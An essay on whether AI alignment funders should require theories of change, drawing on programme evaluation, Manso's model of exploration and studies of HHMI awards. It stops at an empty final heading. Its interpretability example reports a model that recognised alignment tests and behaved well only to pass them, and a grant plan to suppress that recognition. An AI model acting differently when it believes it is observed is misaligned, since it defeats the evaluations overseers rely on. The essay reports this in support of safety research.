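# Should Alignment Funders Require Theories of Change for the Research They Support?

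## What is a theory of change, and what would it mean to require one?

A theory of change is an explicit chain of steps and assumptions leading from a piece of work to a desired result in the world. The idea comes from the evaluation of social programmes and has since spread to research funding. Some funders of AI alignment research now ask applicants to write a theory of change. Critics object that nobody can foresee the uses of the most valuable research, so a funder who asks for a theory of change in advance will turn such research away.

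Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, especially as they become more capable. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of an annual survey of the field, lists some of the difficulties. Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic. A system that pursues a goal also has a reason to resist being switched off or changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified. The example below comes from interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings.

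### From job training to research grants

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who helped create programme evaluation, made the case for theories of change in an essay for the Aspen Institute, *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). American foundations were then paying for large neighbourhood initiatives that tried to improve schools, health care, housing and employment together. Evaluators could measure whether school attendance or unemployment had changed, but they could rarely explain why. Weiss argued that every social programme rests on theories about how it will work, whether or not anyone has stated them, and that evaluators should write these out in fine detail and check each step.

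Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The theory is that if they learn skills and good habits, they will find jobs. She broke this into fifteen small steps. Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up and keep attending; the trainers must teach well; jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby; employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Any of these steps can fail, which helps explain why even the best schemes raised employment among participants by only 5 to 10 per cent.

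Weiss had in mind programmes that were already running, and she wanted to understand them more than to judge them. She also didn't expect each programme to work through a single causal chain. A counsellor may help a young woman by giving her insight into her situation, serving as a role model, telling her about jobs or sending her to someone else who can help, and several of these may work at once. Weiss thought that, until better evidence came in, limiting the inquiry to a single set of assumptions would probably do harm.

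The Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change later turned the idea into a planning method, which Anderson (2005), in *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, describes for people who run planning meetings. The group starts from the long-term goal and works backwards, asking at each stage what must already be true. Each of these preconditions must be necessary for the goal, and together they must be sufficient. The group waits until it has the full set before choosing its activities, deciding how to measure each precondition, and writing down the assumptions that connect them. This is much stricter than what Weiss proposed, and it is probably too strict for research, because hardly any scientist could list a sufficient set of conditions for a discovery to matter.

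Brian Belcher and Rachel Claus adapted the method to research projects in td-net's *Theory of change* (2020), a short guide from the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences. In their version, which the rest of this discussion broadly follows, the activity is what the researchers do, and the output is what they produce, such as a finding or a tool. The user is whoever takes up the output, and the outcome is what the user then does differently. Assumptions are the reasons for expecting each step to follow from the one before. Belcher and Claus add that a project contributes to its overall goal but is not accountable for it. Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020) give the reason in *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research*. Researchers control their own activities and outputs, but they can only influence the people who might use those outputs, and they have even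 less influence over what happens afterwards.

### A two-year interpretability grant as a chain

When the AI company Anthropic ran alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity corresponding to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent.

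A university team applying for two years of funding to develop such methods further might give the following theory of change.

| Step | What has to happen | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity | The team finds, in openly available models, a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether the model believes it is in a test. | The pattern exists and is simple enough to find in the time. |
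| 2. Output | The team publishes a method that weakens the pattern, so that tests show how the model would otherwise behave. | The method disturbs little else in the model and does better than cheaper fixes, such as more realistic tests. |
| 3. Transfer | The method works on the newest commercial models. | Those models resemble the ones the team studied. |
| 4. User | Testing staff at an AI company apply the method before a release. | The staff know of the method, have access to the model's internals and can spare the time. |
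| 5. Outcome | The company retrains or holds back a model that does badly. | Managers trust the evidence and accept the delay. |

The team controls the first two steps and has some influence over the third, but the last two depend on other people. Some of the assumptions can be debated before anyone spends money. On step 2, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025), which includes Nanda and colleagues, expects more realistic tests to help for a while and then fail as models learn to recognise them, which favours the method. On step 3, the same team thinks that the first truly dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, will look roughly like today's language models. A reader who doubts this has reason to doubt the grant. The whole table also assumes that the method will be ready in time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI is advancing so fast that interpretability may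 not mature in time to matter, and a method that arrives in month twenty-four has to work on models that did not exist in month one.

Writing the table takes an afternoon. It may be worth doing even if no funder reads it, since reading the right-hand column might lead a team to talk to a company's testing staff in the second month instead of the twentieth.

Long chains are also less likely to succeed than they look. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 per cent. One very unlikely step can reduce that chance more than several moderately uncertain ones. If four steps each have a 95 per cent chance and the fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five succeed is about 16 per cent.

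This way of reasoning has a history in the study of government. Pressman and Wildavsky (1973), in *Implementation*, followed a federal agency's attempt to create jobs in Oakland, California, and counted the clearances it needed. Even on generous assumptions, the chance of success dropped sharply as the number of clearances grew, and Pressman and Wildavsky wondered how any federal programme ever worked. But many programmes do work, and Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the argument's result depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that its model fitted only one special case.

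Nobody has measured the grant's 80 per cent either, and its steps are probably not independent, because a company that helped to design the method is more likely both to use it and to act on what it finds. If 80 per cent is each step's chance *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*, multiplying is correct whether or not the steps are independent. If it is each step's chance regardless of the others, the chance that every step succeeds could be anywhere between zero and 80 per cent.

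A single chain also leaves out the other ways the work might be useful. Two independent routes at 33 per cent each give a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A more exploratory project might have twenty possible uses at 5 per cent each. If the uses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent, yet an applicant who has to present one chain can offer only a 5 per cent chance. This seems to be the critics' best arithmetic, but it deserves the same suspicion as the Oakland calculation, because an applicant can invent twenty routes as easily as an 80 per cent estimate.

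### Four demands that the debate runs together

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the critics' case in a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and Ngo asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years. Ngo was objecting both to having to explain where the work leads and to having to get there soon. A funder could drop either requirement and keep the other.

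Four demands need separating:

- **A theory of change** asks by what steps the work would help, and what would have to be true at each step.
- **A milestone** is a result promised for a set date, on which continued funding may depend.
- **A short horizon** gives the researcher little time before support comes up for review or ends.
- **A relevance test** asks only whether the work bears on alignment at all.

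The university team would have a clear theory of change without milestones if it submitted its table and then received two years of money with no dated promises. A project can also have milestones without a clear theory of change. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler components in the hope that people can interpret each one. The researchers had numerical targets, chiefly how accurately the components reproduced the original activity, and their scores improved. A funder who had set those scores as milestones would have thought the project was on schedule. But looking back, Nanda and colleagues could not tell what a better score meant for any goal they cared about, and they judged that they had made much slower progress than they could have.

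Milestones can mislead in this way because they mostly record whether people did the work. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a commentary on a later article by Weiss, describes a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but not through the mechanism its designers believed in. Checking dated deliverables would not expose the error. A written theory of change at least records what each deliverable is for, but it does not by itself alert anyone to such an error. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, criticises the team for never explaining how a researcher would notice that a measurable proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

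A project's time horizon is also separate from whether it has a theory of change. DeepMind's team starts its "focused" projects from a theory of change. Its exploratory projects follow the researchers' curiosity instead, but the team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. So the projects with the loosest theory face some of the earliest reviews. They still have to pass something like a relevance test. The researchers should begin in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, and Google DeepMind asks for at least one "somewhat plausible story" of how the work would help, which is far less than five steps with an assumption attached to each.

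### How strong a requirement, and for what purpose?

A funder who "requires" a theory of change may only ask about it in a phone call. A stricter funder asks for a written answer but doesn't score it. A still stricter one has reviewers score the answer and ranks applicants partly by that score. The strictest funders also hold teams to the theory at renewal, so a team that has departed from its plan must justify the change or lose its funding.

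Suppose that in month ten the university team concludes that no simple pattern for test recognition exists, but notices that models keep a detailed internal representation of the person they are talking to. If the theory of change came up only in conversation, the team follows the new lead. If the funder has it in an unscored document, someone spends a day rewriting it. If scoring does harm, it does so before the grant begins, when a rival with a tidier and perhaps less honest chain may win the money. If the theory is binding, the team is under pressure to keep looking for a pattern it no longer believes in. The objection from free exploration is therefore much stronger against a binding theory than against a conversation, where it has very little force.

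The amount of detail matters too. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives the theory of change for that whole line of research in one sentence: researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can quickly develop monitoring and control tools that have measurable effects on safety. It doesn't specify who would use the tools or what assumptions the theory depends on. The checklist for reviewers in *Theory of change*, an entry on a discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, calls for the evidence and assumptions behind every step, the relative confidence in each, and the actor who takes it. Among public funders, the European Union's Horizon Europe programme includes an "Impact Pathway" in its application forms, which the European Commission's *Journey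 of Progress* treats as a use of theory of change.

Either the applicant or the funder could write the theory of change. An applicant's covers one project, while a funder's covers a whole programme of grants, so individual projects need not restate it. For example, a funder might reason that thirty groups studying the internals of models will probably yield a few methods that companies want, without asking any group to show that its own work will produce one. *Mapping Change*, a guide for grant makers, presents the exercise as something a foundation can do alone or with its grantees. Even organisations that recommend theories of change can be slow to publish their own. Charity Entrepreneurship, which teaches them to people starting new charities, admitted in a post on the subject that its own website had not carried one until that day.

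A funder may want a written theory of change in order to select projects, steer them, or hold grantees to account for the money. Steering is closest to what Weiss had in mind, and evaluators have some experience with it. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the approach had, in at least one case, identified parts of a programme that it did not need. It also found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory. Six evaluations of programmes are weak evidence for using theories of change on research, and they provide no evidence that reviewers can pick better projects by scoring theories in advance.

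Accountability fits research awkwardly. A funder can fairly ask the university team whether it did the work in steps 1 and 2, but the team largely cannot control whether a company's managers then delay a release. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Impact Evaluation Methods* adds two general difficulties, which are that effects may appear long after the research ends and that it is hard to say which research caused them. Using one document for both steering and accountability creates a further problem, because steering works best when researchers admit which step they doubt most. Weiss observed that canny people in community programmes do not always reveal all their assumptions, because doing so exposes them to criticism. A researcher whose renewal depends on the document has at least as much reason not to mention the weak step.

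These differences matter when interpreting the economic evidence, most of which concerns horizons, milestones and the terms of renewal. If scientists do better work on long, secure awards, that counts against short horizons and unforgiving reviews, but it does not show that asking them at the outset how their work might help would make their work worse. Only part of the evidence, mainly public funders' experience with impact statements, comes close to testing theories of change themselves.

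## Why might tolerating failure produce more breakthroughs?

Researchers must often choose between a method that works fairly well and an untested one that will probably do worse at first but could prove much better. Economists call using the known method exploitation and trying the new one exploration. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how an employer or funder should pay someone to explore. His answer differs sharply from ordinary pay for performance and is funders' main theoretical reason to tolerate failure.

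### Two methods and two periods

Manso's model has two periods. In each, the researcher can use the known method, try a new one, or slack off, and the work either succeeds or fails. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds, but the only way to learn how often the new one does is to try it. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the known one.

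Suppose that the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 4/9 chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise it never works. Its chance of success on the first try is therefore 4/9 × 0.9, or 0.40. A sensible explorer tries it first, keeps it after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure. The expected number of successes over the two periods is

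0.40 + (0.40 × 0.90) + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.40 + 0.36 + 0.30 = 1.06,

against 1.00 for using the known method twice. Exploring costs 0.10 of a success in the first period and gains 0.16 in the second, when the researcher has a better idea of which method to use. Even a failure is informative, since it cuts the chance that the new method is good from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Now suppose the funder renews only researchers who succeed in the first period. Someone using the known method has a 50 per cent chance of renewal, and an explorer has a 40 per cent chance. Anyone who mainly wants to keep a laboratory open will choose the known method, although it is the worse plan. Even a researcher who cares only about results has little reason left to explore, because an explorer who fails can no longer go back to the known method. Exploring now yields 0.76 expected successes, and the known method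 yields 0.75.

Exploring isn't always worthwhile, though. If the chance that the new method is good drops from 4/9 to 1/3 and nothing else changes, the total becomes 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.92, and the researcher should stick with the known method. The break-even chance is about 40 per cent. More generally, let *p* be the known method's success rate, *a* the new method's expected rate on the first try, and *b* its expected rate after one success. Exploring yields more successes when *a* is greater than *p*/(1 + *b* − *p*), a threshold of about 0.36 here.

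A longer horizon lowers that bar. With three periods instead of two, the project with a one-in-three chance becomes worthwhile again, at 1.54 expected successes against 1.50, because the researcher has two periods to use what they learned in the first. Manso points out that working in a team has the same effect, since one member's discovery helps all the others.

### What the funder should pay for

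Manso assumes that the funder can't see which method the researcher is using and can pay only for results. The cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore pays nothing for a success in the first period, because early success is more likely with the known method and rewarding it would partly reward not exploring. The contract pays mainly for two successes in a row, which an explorer achieves 36 per cent of the time in the example and a user of the known method only 25 per cent. It also pays for a failure followed by a success, to keep the researcher working after a bad start. A researcher who succeeds first and fails later gets nothing.

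A funder can tolerate early failure without paying for it. In the example, exploring makes two successes 1.44 times as likely as the known method does, but makes an early failure only 1.2 times as likely. Late success is the better sign that someone explored, so the funder should reward it and not punish early failure. Paying for failure can make sense when exploration is what Manso calls radical. Suppose the known method works 80 per cent of the time, while the new one has a 70 per cent chance of always working and otherwise never works. Exploring still produces slightly more expected successes over two attempts, 1.64 against 1.60, but it now makes an early failure 1.5 times as likely and two successes only about 1.1 times as likely. Even then the funder has to keep a large reward for late success, or people could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

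The researcher also has to believe that the late reward will come. If a funder can commit to only one period at a time, paying for early success encourages the researcher to use the known method, and paying for early failure encourages idleness. If exploring takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the researcher to do it. If it takes less, short contracts can work, but they cost the funder more than one long contract would. For work with a known method, short contracts do just as well as long ones.

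Manso calls job security essential in the abstract, but the paper's analysis of termination is more qualified. The threat of termination discourages both slacking and exploring. If researchers are mostly tempted to slack, the funder may do best to terminate more of them than would otherwise be efficient. If they are mostly tempted to play safe, the funder should commit to keeping them on, even in some cases where letting them go would later save money. The case for never terminating therefore depends on which temptation is stronger, and the same uncertainty applies to staged funding, in which money arrives in instalments.

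Prompt feedback matters because, in this example, the whole advantage of exploring comes from learning the result in time to change course. If the funder knows how the first period went but doesn't say, a researcher who tries the new method and has to continue with it can expect 0.80 successes, compared with 1.00 from the known method. Manso's feedback carries no penalty and is meant to help the researcher decide what to do next.

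Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, had already reached a similar conclusion about weak incentives without modelling exploration. In this model, a worker's output is effort plus random noise, and the employer pays a salary plus a share of the output. A larger share gives the worker more reason to work hard, but it also makes the worker's income depend more on luck. The best share is 1/(1 + *rkσ*²), where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *k* is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If *rk* = 1, raising the variance from 1 to 9 cuts the best share from a half to a tenth. Innovation is risky, slow and hard to compare with other work, so its output is a very noisy measure of effort, and pay should depend on it only weakly.

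Holmström also warned against mixing tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure. Strong rewards for the first kind draw attention away from the second, so a grant that pays for reports and datasets on fixed dates will tend to produce those at the expense of work that is harder to measure. If rewards are weak, the funder has to make up for them by watching the work more closely. Manso agrees that a funder who gets even a rough indication of what the researcher did should use it, and rely on it more as it becomes more accurate. Both accounts combine tolerance for failure with quite a lot of attention to how people spend their time.

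### Lemonade stands, gold mines and venture capital

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for twenty periods, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried selling anywhere else. The most profitable strategy was to move to the school and sell a sweet, cheap, pink lemonade. Moving there without making large changes to the recipe and price earned less than staying in the business district.

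Ederer and Manso assigned participants at random to five pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Participants | First ten periods spent away from the business district (per cent) | Ended at the school (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60 | 60 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51 | 40 |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods only | 47 | 82 | 80 |
| The same, but the session ends after ten periods if profits are low | 71 | 47 | 45 |
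| The same threat, with compensation if the session ends early | 78 | 59 | 65 |

The group paid a share of late profits also earned the highest average profit, at 111 francs (the experiment's currency) per period, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the group paid a share of all profits, even though its members received less pay on average. They didn't slack during the unpaid first half, and they spent longer on their decisions than the fixed-wage group did.

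The fixed-wage group is perhaps the most useful comparison for funders. Its members could fail without losing pay, yet they explored less than the group with late rewards. Only 55 per cent of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent of the late-reward group. A funder who hands over money and asks no questions is offering something close to a fixed wage. The gap would probably be smaller in research, because scientists usually care more about their results than participants do about an imaginary lemonade stand.

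The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of late rewards. But participants could reach the required profit without exploring, and Ederer and Manso say their prediction depended crucially on this. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect. The figures for where people ended up also leave out those whose sessions ended early. If one compares everyone's location after ten periods instead, the threat still does harm, but the benefit of compensation is no longer statistically clear.

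Another possible explanation is that participants inferred the right strategy from the pay scheme itself. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more participants both the late-profit and the all-profit schemes and had each roll a die to decide which would apply. Of those who got the late-profit scheme, 69 per cent ended at the school, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

A second experiment, with thirty people, closely resembled the arithmetic above. In each of two periods, they could prospect on one of two mountains. The first yielded gold half the time, and the second yielded it either always or never. When the second had a 35 per cent chance of always yielding gold, exploring it was only slightly the better plan, yet 24 of the 30 did so when they were paid only for the second period, compared with 9 when they were paid for both. When the chance was 5 per cent, the employer did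 better by paying for both periods, earning about 76 gold nuggets against 59, mainly because 17 of the 30 stayed at home during the first period when it was unpaid.

These results come from short games in which the experimenters deliberately put the best lemonade strategy far from the default. In real research, nothing guarantees that a better approach exists. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment in China and the United States. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

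Investors with their own money at stake provide a more realistic test. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, studied venture-backed companies that later went public. They measured an investor's tolerance by how long it had kept funding earlier companies that it eventually wrote off, and a company's innovation by its patents and their impact. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, particularly where the risk of failure was high. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the link was much stronger when the investor invested early, and it lasted for years after the company went public.

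Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors simply pick more inventive companies, and concluded that this did not explain their results. It seems harder to correct for the fact that every company in their sample had done well enough to go public, which leaves out the money patient investors lost on companies that never recovered. The study is therefore good evidence that tolerance and invention go together among companies that went public, but much weaker evidence that tolerance pays overall. The best-known comparison of working scientists, which Manso co-wrote, concerns researchers on long awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

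### What the model leaves to the funder's judgement

Manso's model shows how to encourage exploration, but exploration is not always worthwhile. With the numbers used in the paper's own charts, exploring yields 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.00 for the known method. The charts show the cheapest way to induce exploration, but whether the funder should want it is a separate calculation. A funder should be much more tolerant of failure in a field with many promising untested ideas than in one where most untested ideas are hopeless. Funders need knowledge of the field to tell which kind they are in, and no contract can replace that knowledge.

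The model also depends on everyone being able to recognise a success. If they can't, the funder can't pay the late reward to the right people and is left with something like the fixed wage. In the interpretability example, the funder could easily check whether the university team had published its method, but might wait years to learn whether the method had changed any company's decision. Research results are also rarely plain successes or failures. Manso accepts that if the new method can produce a spectacular early result, the funder may do well to reward it at once.

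### Is a theory of change an early test or a form of feedback?

A theory of change that applicants write before they start can't be an early test in Manso's sense, because there is no result to judge yet. Manso leaves out selection, and leaves the question of how to attract creative people while avoiding conventional ones to later research. But scoring the document could have a similar effect. Reviewers who reward confidence in the first step will prefer the known method, at 0.50, to the new one, at 0.40. The new method is the better plan only because the researcher will learn from the first period and change course after a failure. Applicants can't show this on a form with room for only one chain of steps, but they could if the form included a question about what they will do if step 1 fails.

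Once the grant has started, the effect of a theory of change depends on how the funder uses it. If the funder stops the money when the university team's first step fails, the theory of change becomes an early test, and teams that expect this will promise patterns they already half know how to find. It works more like the feedback Manso describes if the funder discusses what the failure means and keeps funding the team.

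The value of that feedback depends on what the funder knows. Manso has in mind someone like a venture capitalist, who may understand better than the founder whether a product will sell. An alignment funder will seldom know more than the team about what is inside a language model, but it may well know more about whether testing staff at AI companies want such a method and could get the access they need to use it. Feedback based on a theory of change should therefore help most with the later steps and little with the first two, which are the exploratory ones.

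A written theory of change might also help with the closer monitoring that Holmström recommends. A funder who can see what a team assumed and what it tried can better distinguish an honest failure from idleness, and can therefore tolerate more failure. But a team whose renewal depends on the document has a reason to hide its doubts. For monitoring, a funder would probably learn more from a research log or a day in the laboratory, since both are harder to embellish than a forecast of impact.

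## Did scientists on long, flexible awards make more breakthroughs?

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the prediction of Manso's model on working scientists. They compared life scientists on awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity that tolerates early failure, with accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. By their main estimate, an HHMI award almost doubled the number of papers a scientist wrote that were among the 1 per cent most cited of their year. The size of that effect, and how much of it the award caused, are still disputed.

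The study opens with Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. Capecchi took the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and when he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers' report began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

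NIH money paid for Capecchi's discovery and nobody made him keep to the plan, so his story isn't a simple case against project grants. The problem was the risk he carried, since by his own account his funding would have ended if he hadn't had strong data in time. Biologists had obvious uses for a way to switch off a chosen gene in a mouse, but the reviewers doubted the first step, that the method would work. A theory of change for the project would have been weak in that step and strong in the later ones, and a reviewer who scored it step by step would probably have marked it down for the same reason.

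### Two ways to pay for a laboratory

The NIH's standard project grant is the R01. Azoulay and colleagues contrast it with the HHMI award on five points.

| | HHMI investigator award | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | The scientist's work in general ("people, not projects") | A particular project |
| Length | Five years at the time of the study | Three to five years |
| First review | Lenient | As strict as any later review |
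| If the funder does not renew | Two further years of support while the laboratory adjusts | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from eminent scientists | Some, from a committee that the applicant never meets |

HHMI's first review was lenient, but investigators still had to pass it. They told Azoulay and colleagues that the reviewers mostly wanted to see that they had taken on new and uncertain projects, and cared less about achievements. HHMI ended the appointments of 15.5 per cent of investigators at the first review and 28.3 per cent at the second, which depended much more on performance. If the second figure applies to those who passed the first, about four in ten lost their appointment by the end of the second review. These terms are generous for research funding, but much less secure than tenure.

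The difference in length is smaller than it appears in the study. On the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón disputes the study's figure of three years for a typical R01. He points out that fewer than 10 per cent of R01s run for three years or less, and that the figure comes from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) gives the usual length as four to five years. HHMI has since lengthened its own term to seven years.

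The two schemes differ more clearly at the end of the term. Scientists who tried to renew an R01 from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, succeeded 45.3 per cent of the time, according to NIGMS (2022). HHMI kept about 85 per cent of its investigators at the first review. Even a successful R01 renewal can arrive late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* found that more than 20 per cent of the R01s renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a break in funding of over 30 days. So an R01 holder in year four has much more reason to worry about future funding than an HHMI investigator at the same stage.

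### The comparison and its results

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The control group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were funded mainly by NIH. The control scientists were unusually good, but the HHMI group was better still, so the study adjusted for this difference in two ways.

The first adjustment was to reweight the controls. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record (publications, NIH funding, age, type of laboratory and so on) to estimate the chance that HHMI would have appointed that person, then gave more weight to the controls who looked most like appointees. In the usual form of this method, a control with a 20 per cent chance of appointment counts about twelve times as much as one with a 2 per cent chance. The second adjustment was to compare how much each group's output rose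 after the date of appointment, instead of comparing levels of output. This removes any constant gap between the groups, but it does not help if the HHMI scientists were already improving faster.

On the preferred estimates, HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39 per cent, papers in the top 5 per cent by citations by 55 per cent, and those in the top 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The effect was larger for more highly cited papers, which is what a funder hoping for breakthroughs would want. The gap between the groups opened only four to five years after appointment, so a funder who had reviewed these scientists' results in year three would have concluded that the award had no effect.

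HHMI investigators also published 35 per cent more "flops", papers that attracted fewer citations than their least cited paper from before appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as evidence of risk-taking, since a committee that had merely picked brilliant people should not have got more bad papers from them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if total output rose by 39 per cent and flops by 35 per cent, flops made up about the same share of the work as before. A scientist who ran a larger laboratory and published more of everything would show much the same increase. Higher output is a less likely explanation for the increase in top-percentile papers, because their share of the total rose by about 40 per cent.

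The subject keywords that indexers attach to medical papers give more direct evidence of exploration. After appointment, HHMI investigators' papers had newer keywords than the controls' papers, their keywords changed more, and a wider range of journals cited them. Ricón finds the result on newness unconvincing because it is not statistically significant in the more robust of the study's before-and-after estimates, and he reads the effect as only about 0.027 years, or ten days. The changes in topic seem to be better evidence that these scientists explored new areas, though they don't show that the scientists made breakthroughs.

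### Did HHMI make better scientists or find them?

The main threat to the study is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who was chosen and not from how they were funded. HHMI looked for scientists who had already had a major success without their mentors. By Ricón's count, the scientists it appointed had previously published, on average, 1.31 times as many papers as the controls and 2.28 times as many top-percentile papers. The most successful HHMI investigator finished with 144 top-percentile papers and the most successful control with 38, although the control group was five times as large.

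Reweighting is supposed to deal with this, but it can only use what is in the data, and HHMI's panel also interviewed candidates and knew their reputations. Ricón notes that the study's model of who got appointed explains only 16 per cent of the variation, and he bets that the rest is not random. The low figure could mean that the panel was partly guessing among excellent candidates, which would make the comparison more reliable, because chance appointments are close to a fair experiment. But it could also mean that the panel saw promise that publication counts miss, in which case the controls are the wrong people to compare with, however they are weighted.

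Ricón compares choosing scientists to picking fund managers. Some of the managers with the best five-year returns are skilled and others were lucky, but their records alone don't show which are which. The lucky ones' returns then fall. Suppose that half of the scientists with four recent top-percentile papers can keep up that rate, while the other half normally write two and were lucky. If HHMI's interviews let it appoint only from the first half, and the controls are an even mixture, the appointees will write four papers in the next period and the controls will average three. The award will seem to have raised output by a third even though it had no effect. For selection alone to produce an apparent effect of 96 per cent, nearly all the controls would have to be scientists who had been lucky. For an effect of 43 per cent, about 60 per cent of them would.

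The 43 per cent figure is the study's own lower estimate for top-percentile papers. According to Ricón, the 96 per cent figure comes from a method that Azoulay and colleagues admit is more exposed to bias from trends that began before the award. For a scientist who would otherwise have written five such papers, the higher estimate implies about ten and the lower about seven. The raw figures are also nearer the lower estimate. The HHMI group started with 2.28 times as many top-percentile papers as the controls, on average, and had 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. These appear to be career totals, which include papers from before appointment. If the controls wrote as many top-percentile papers afterwards as before, the ratio for new papers alone would be about 3.0, roughly a third higher than at the start.

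Azoulay and colleagues had several answers to the worry about selection besides the flops. They interviewed HHMI's senior administrators about what the panel looked for and built those criteria into the weights. Before appointment, the two groups were well matched on the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them, so the HHMI scientists did not yet look more exploratory. The same people, or similar ones, often judge both early-career prizes and HHMI candidates, so HHMI's panel is unlikely to be much better at spotting someone about to branch out. Scientists also could not nominate themselves, and universities had very few nominations to give, so it is less likely that adventurous scientists sought out the award. Azoulay and colleagues still concede that they cannot rule out that the panel could spot people who were about to push the frontier outward.

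The point about nominations is the weakest of these because, as Ricón says, a university that knows HHMI's tastes will nominate accordingly. The delay of four to five years seems stronger. If the controls had just been on a lucky run, they should have started to fall behind within a year or two, once the papers already under way had appeared. A later gap fits better with new lines of work that needed time. However, Ricón sees a rise in the HHMI group's top papers in the study's graphs that is less clear among the controls, and a decline among the controls that the study doesn't explain. On balance, the award probably helped, by an amount closer to the lower estimate than the higher, and possibly below both.

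### Money, feedback and prestige

Even if the effect is real, tolerance of failure might not be the cause. HHMI investigators had larger budgets, which Ricón puts at around $1 million a year, and the extra money alone could raise output. Many also kept applying for NIH grants, though less successfully or less often than before. Their NIH funding fell from 1.35 times the controls' average to 0.82 times.

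Some evidence suggests that money alone does little for output. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated that winning an NIH research grant leads to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 per cent. But they suspect the effect is small because scientists who miss one grant find the money elsewhere. We can infer little from their result about what happens when a laboratory's whole budget grows, and it concerns papers in general, not the most cited ones.

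Cost matters to a funder whatever the mechanism. An award that costs twice as much as ordinary support has to produce twice as many breakthroughs to match it per dollar. It would roughly do so if the 96 per cent estimate is right, but not if the 43 per cent estimate is. Counting all papers per dollar would be a poor guide, because a funder might give up many ordinary papers for one that opens a field.

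HHMI investigators also got detailed criticism from some of the best scientists in their fields, and their appointment probably made it easier to recruit good students. HHMI laboratories produced early-career prize winners at about five times the rate of the controls' laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues think adventurous trainees may have sought out HHMI laboratories, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing talent away from other laboratories. That would make the award look more valuable to science as a whole than it was.

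For these reasons they were cautious about extending the scheme. HHMI supports a small elite, about 250 investigators when Ricón wrote in 2020, and there are not enough eminent scientists to give that kind of attention to everyone with an NIH grant. A funder also can't learn from the study which part of the package to copy, because nobody in the comparison received five years of money without feedback, or one-year grants with close feedback.

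### Later awards of the same kind

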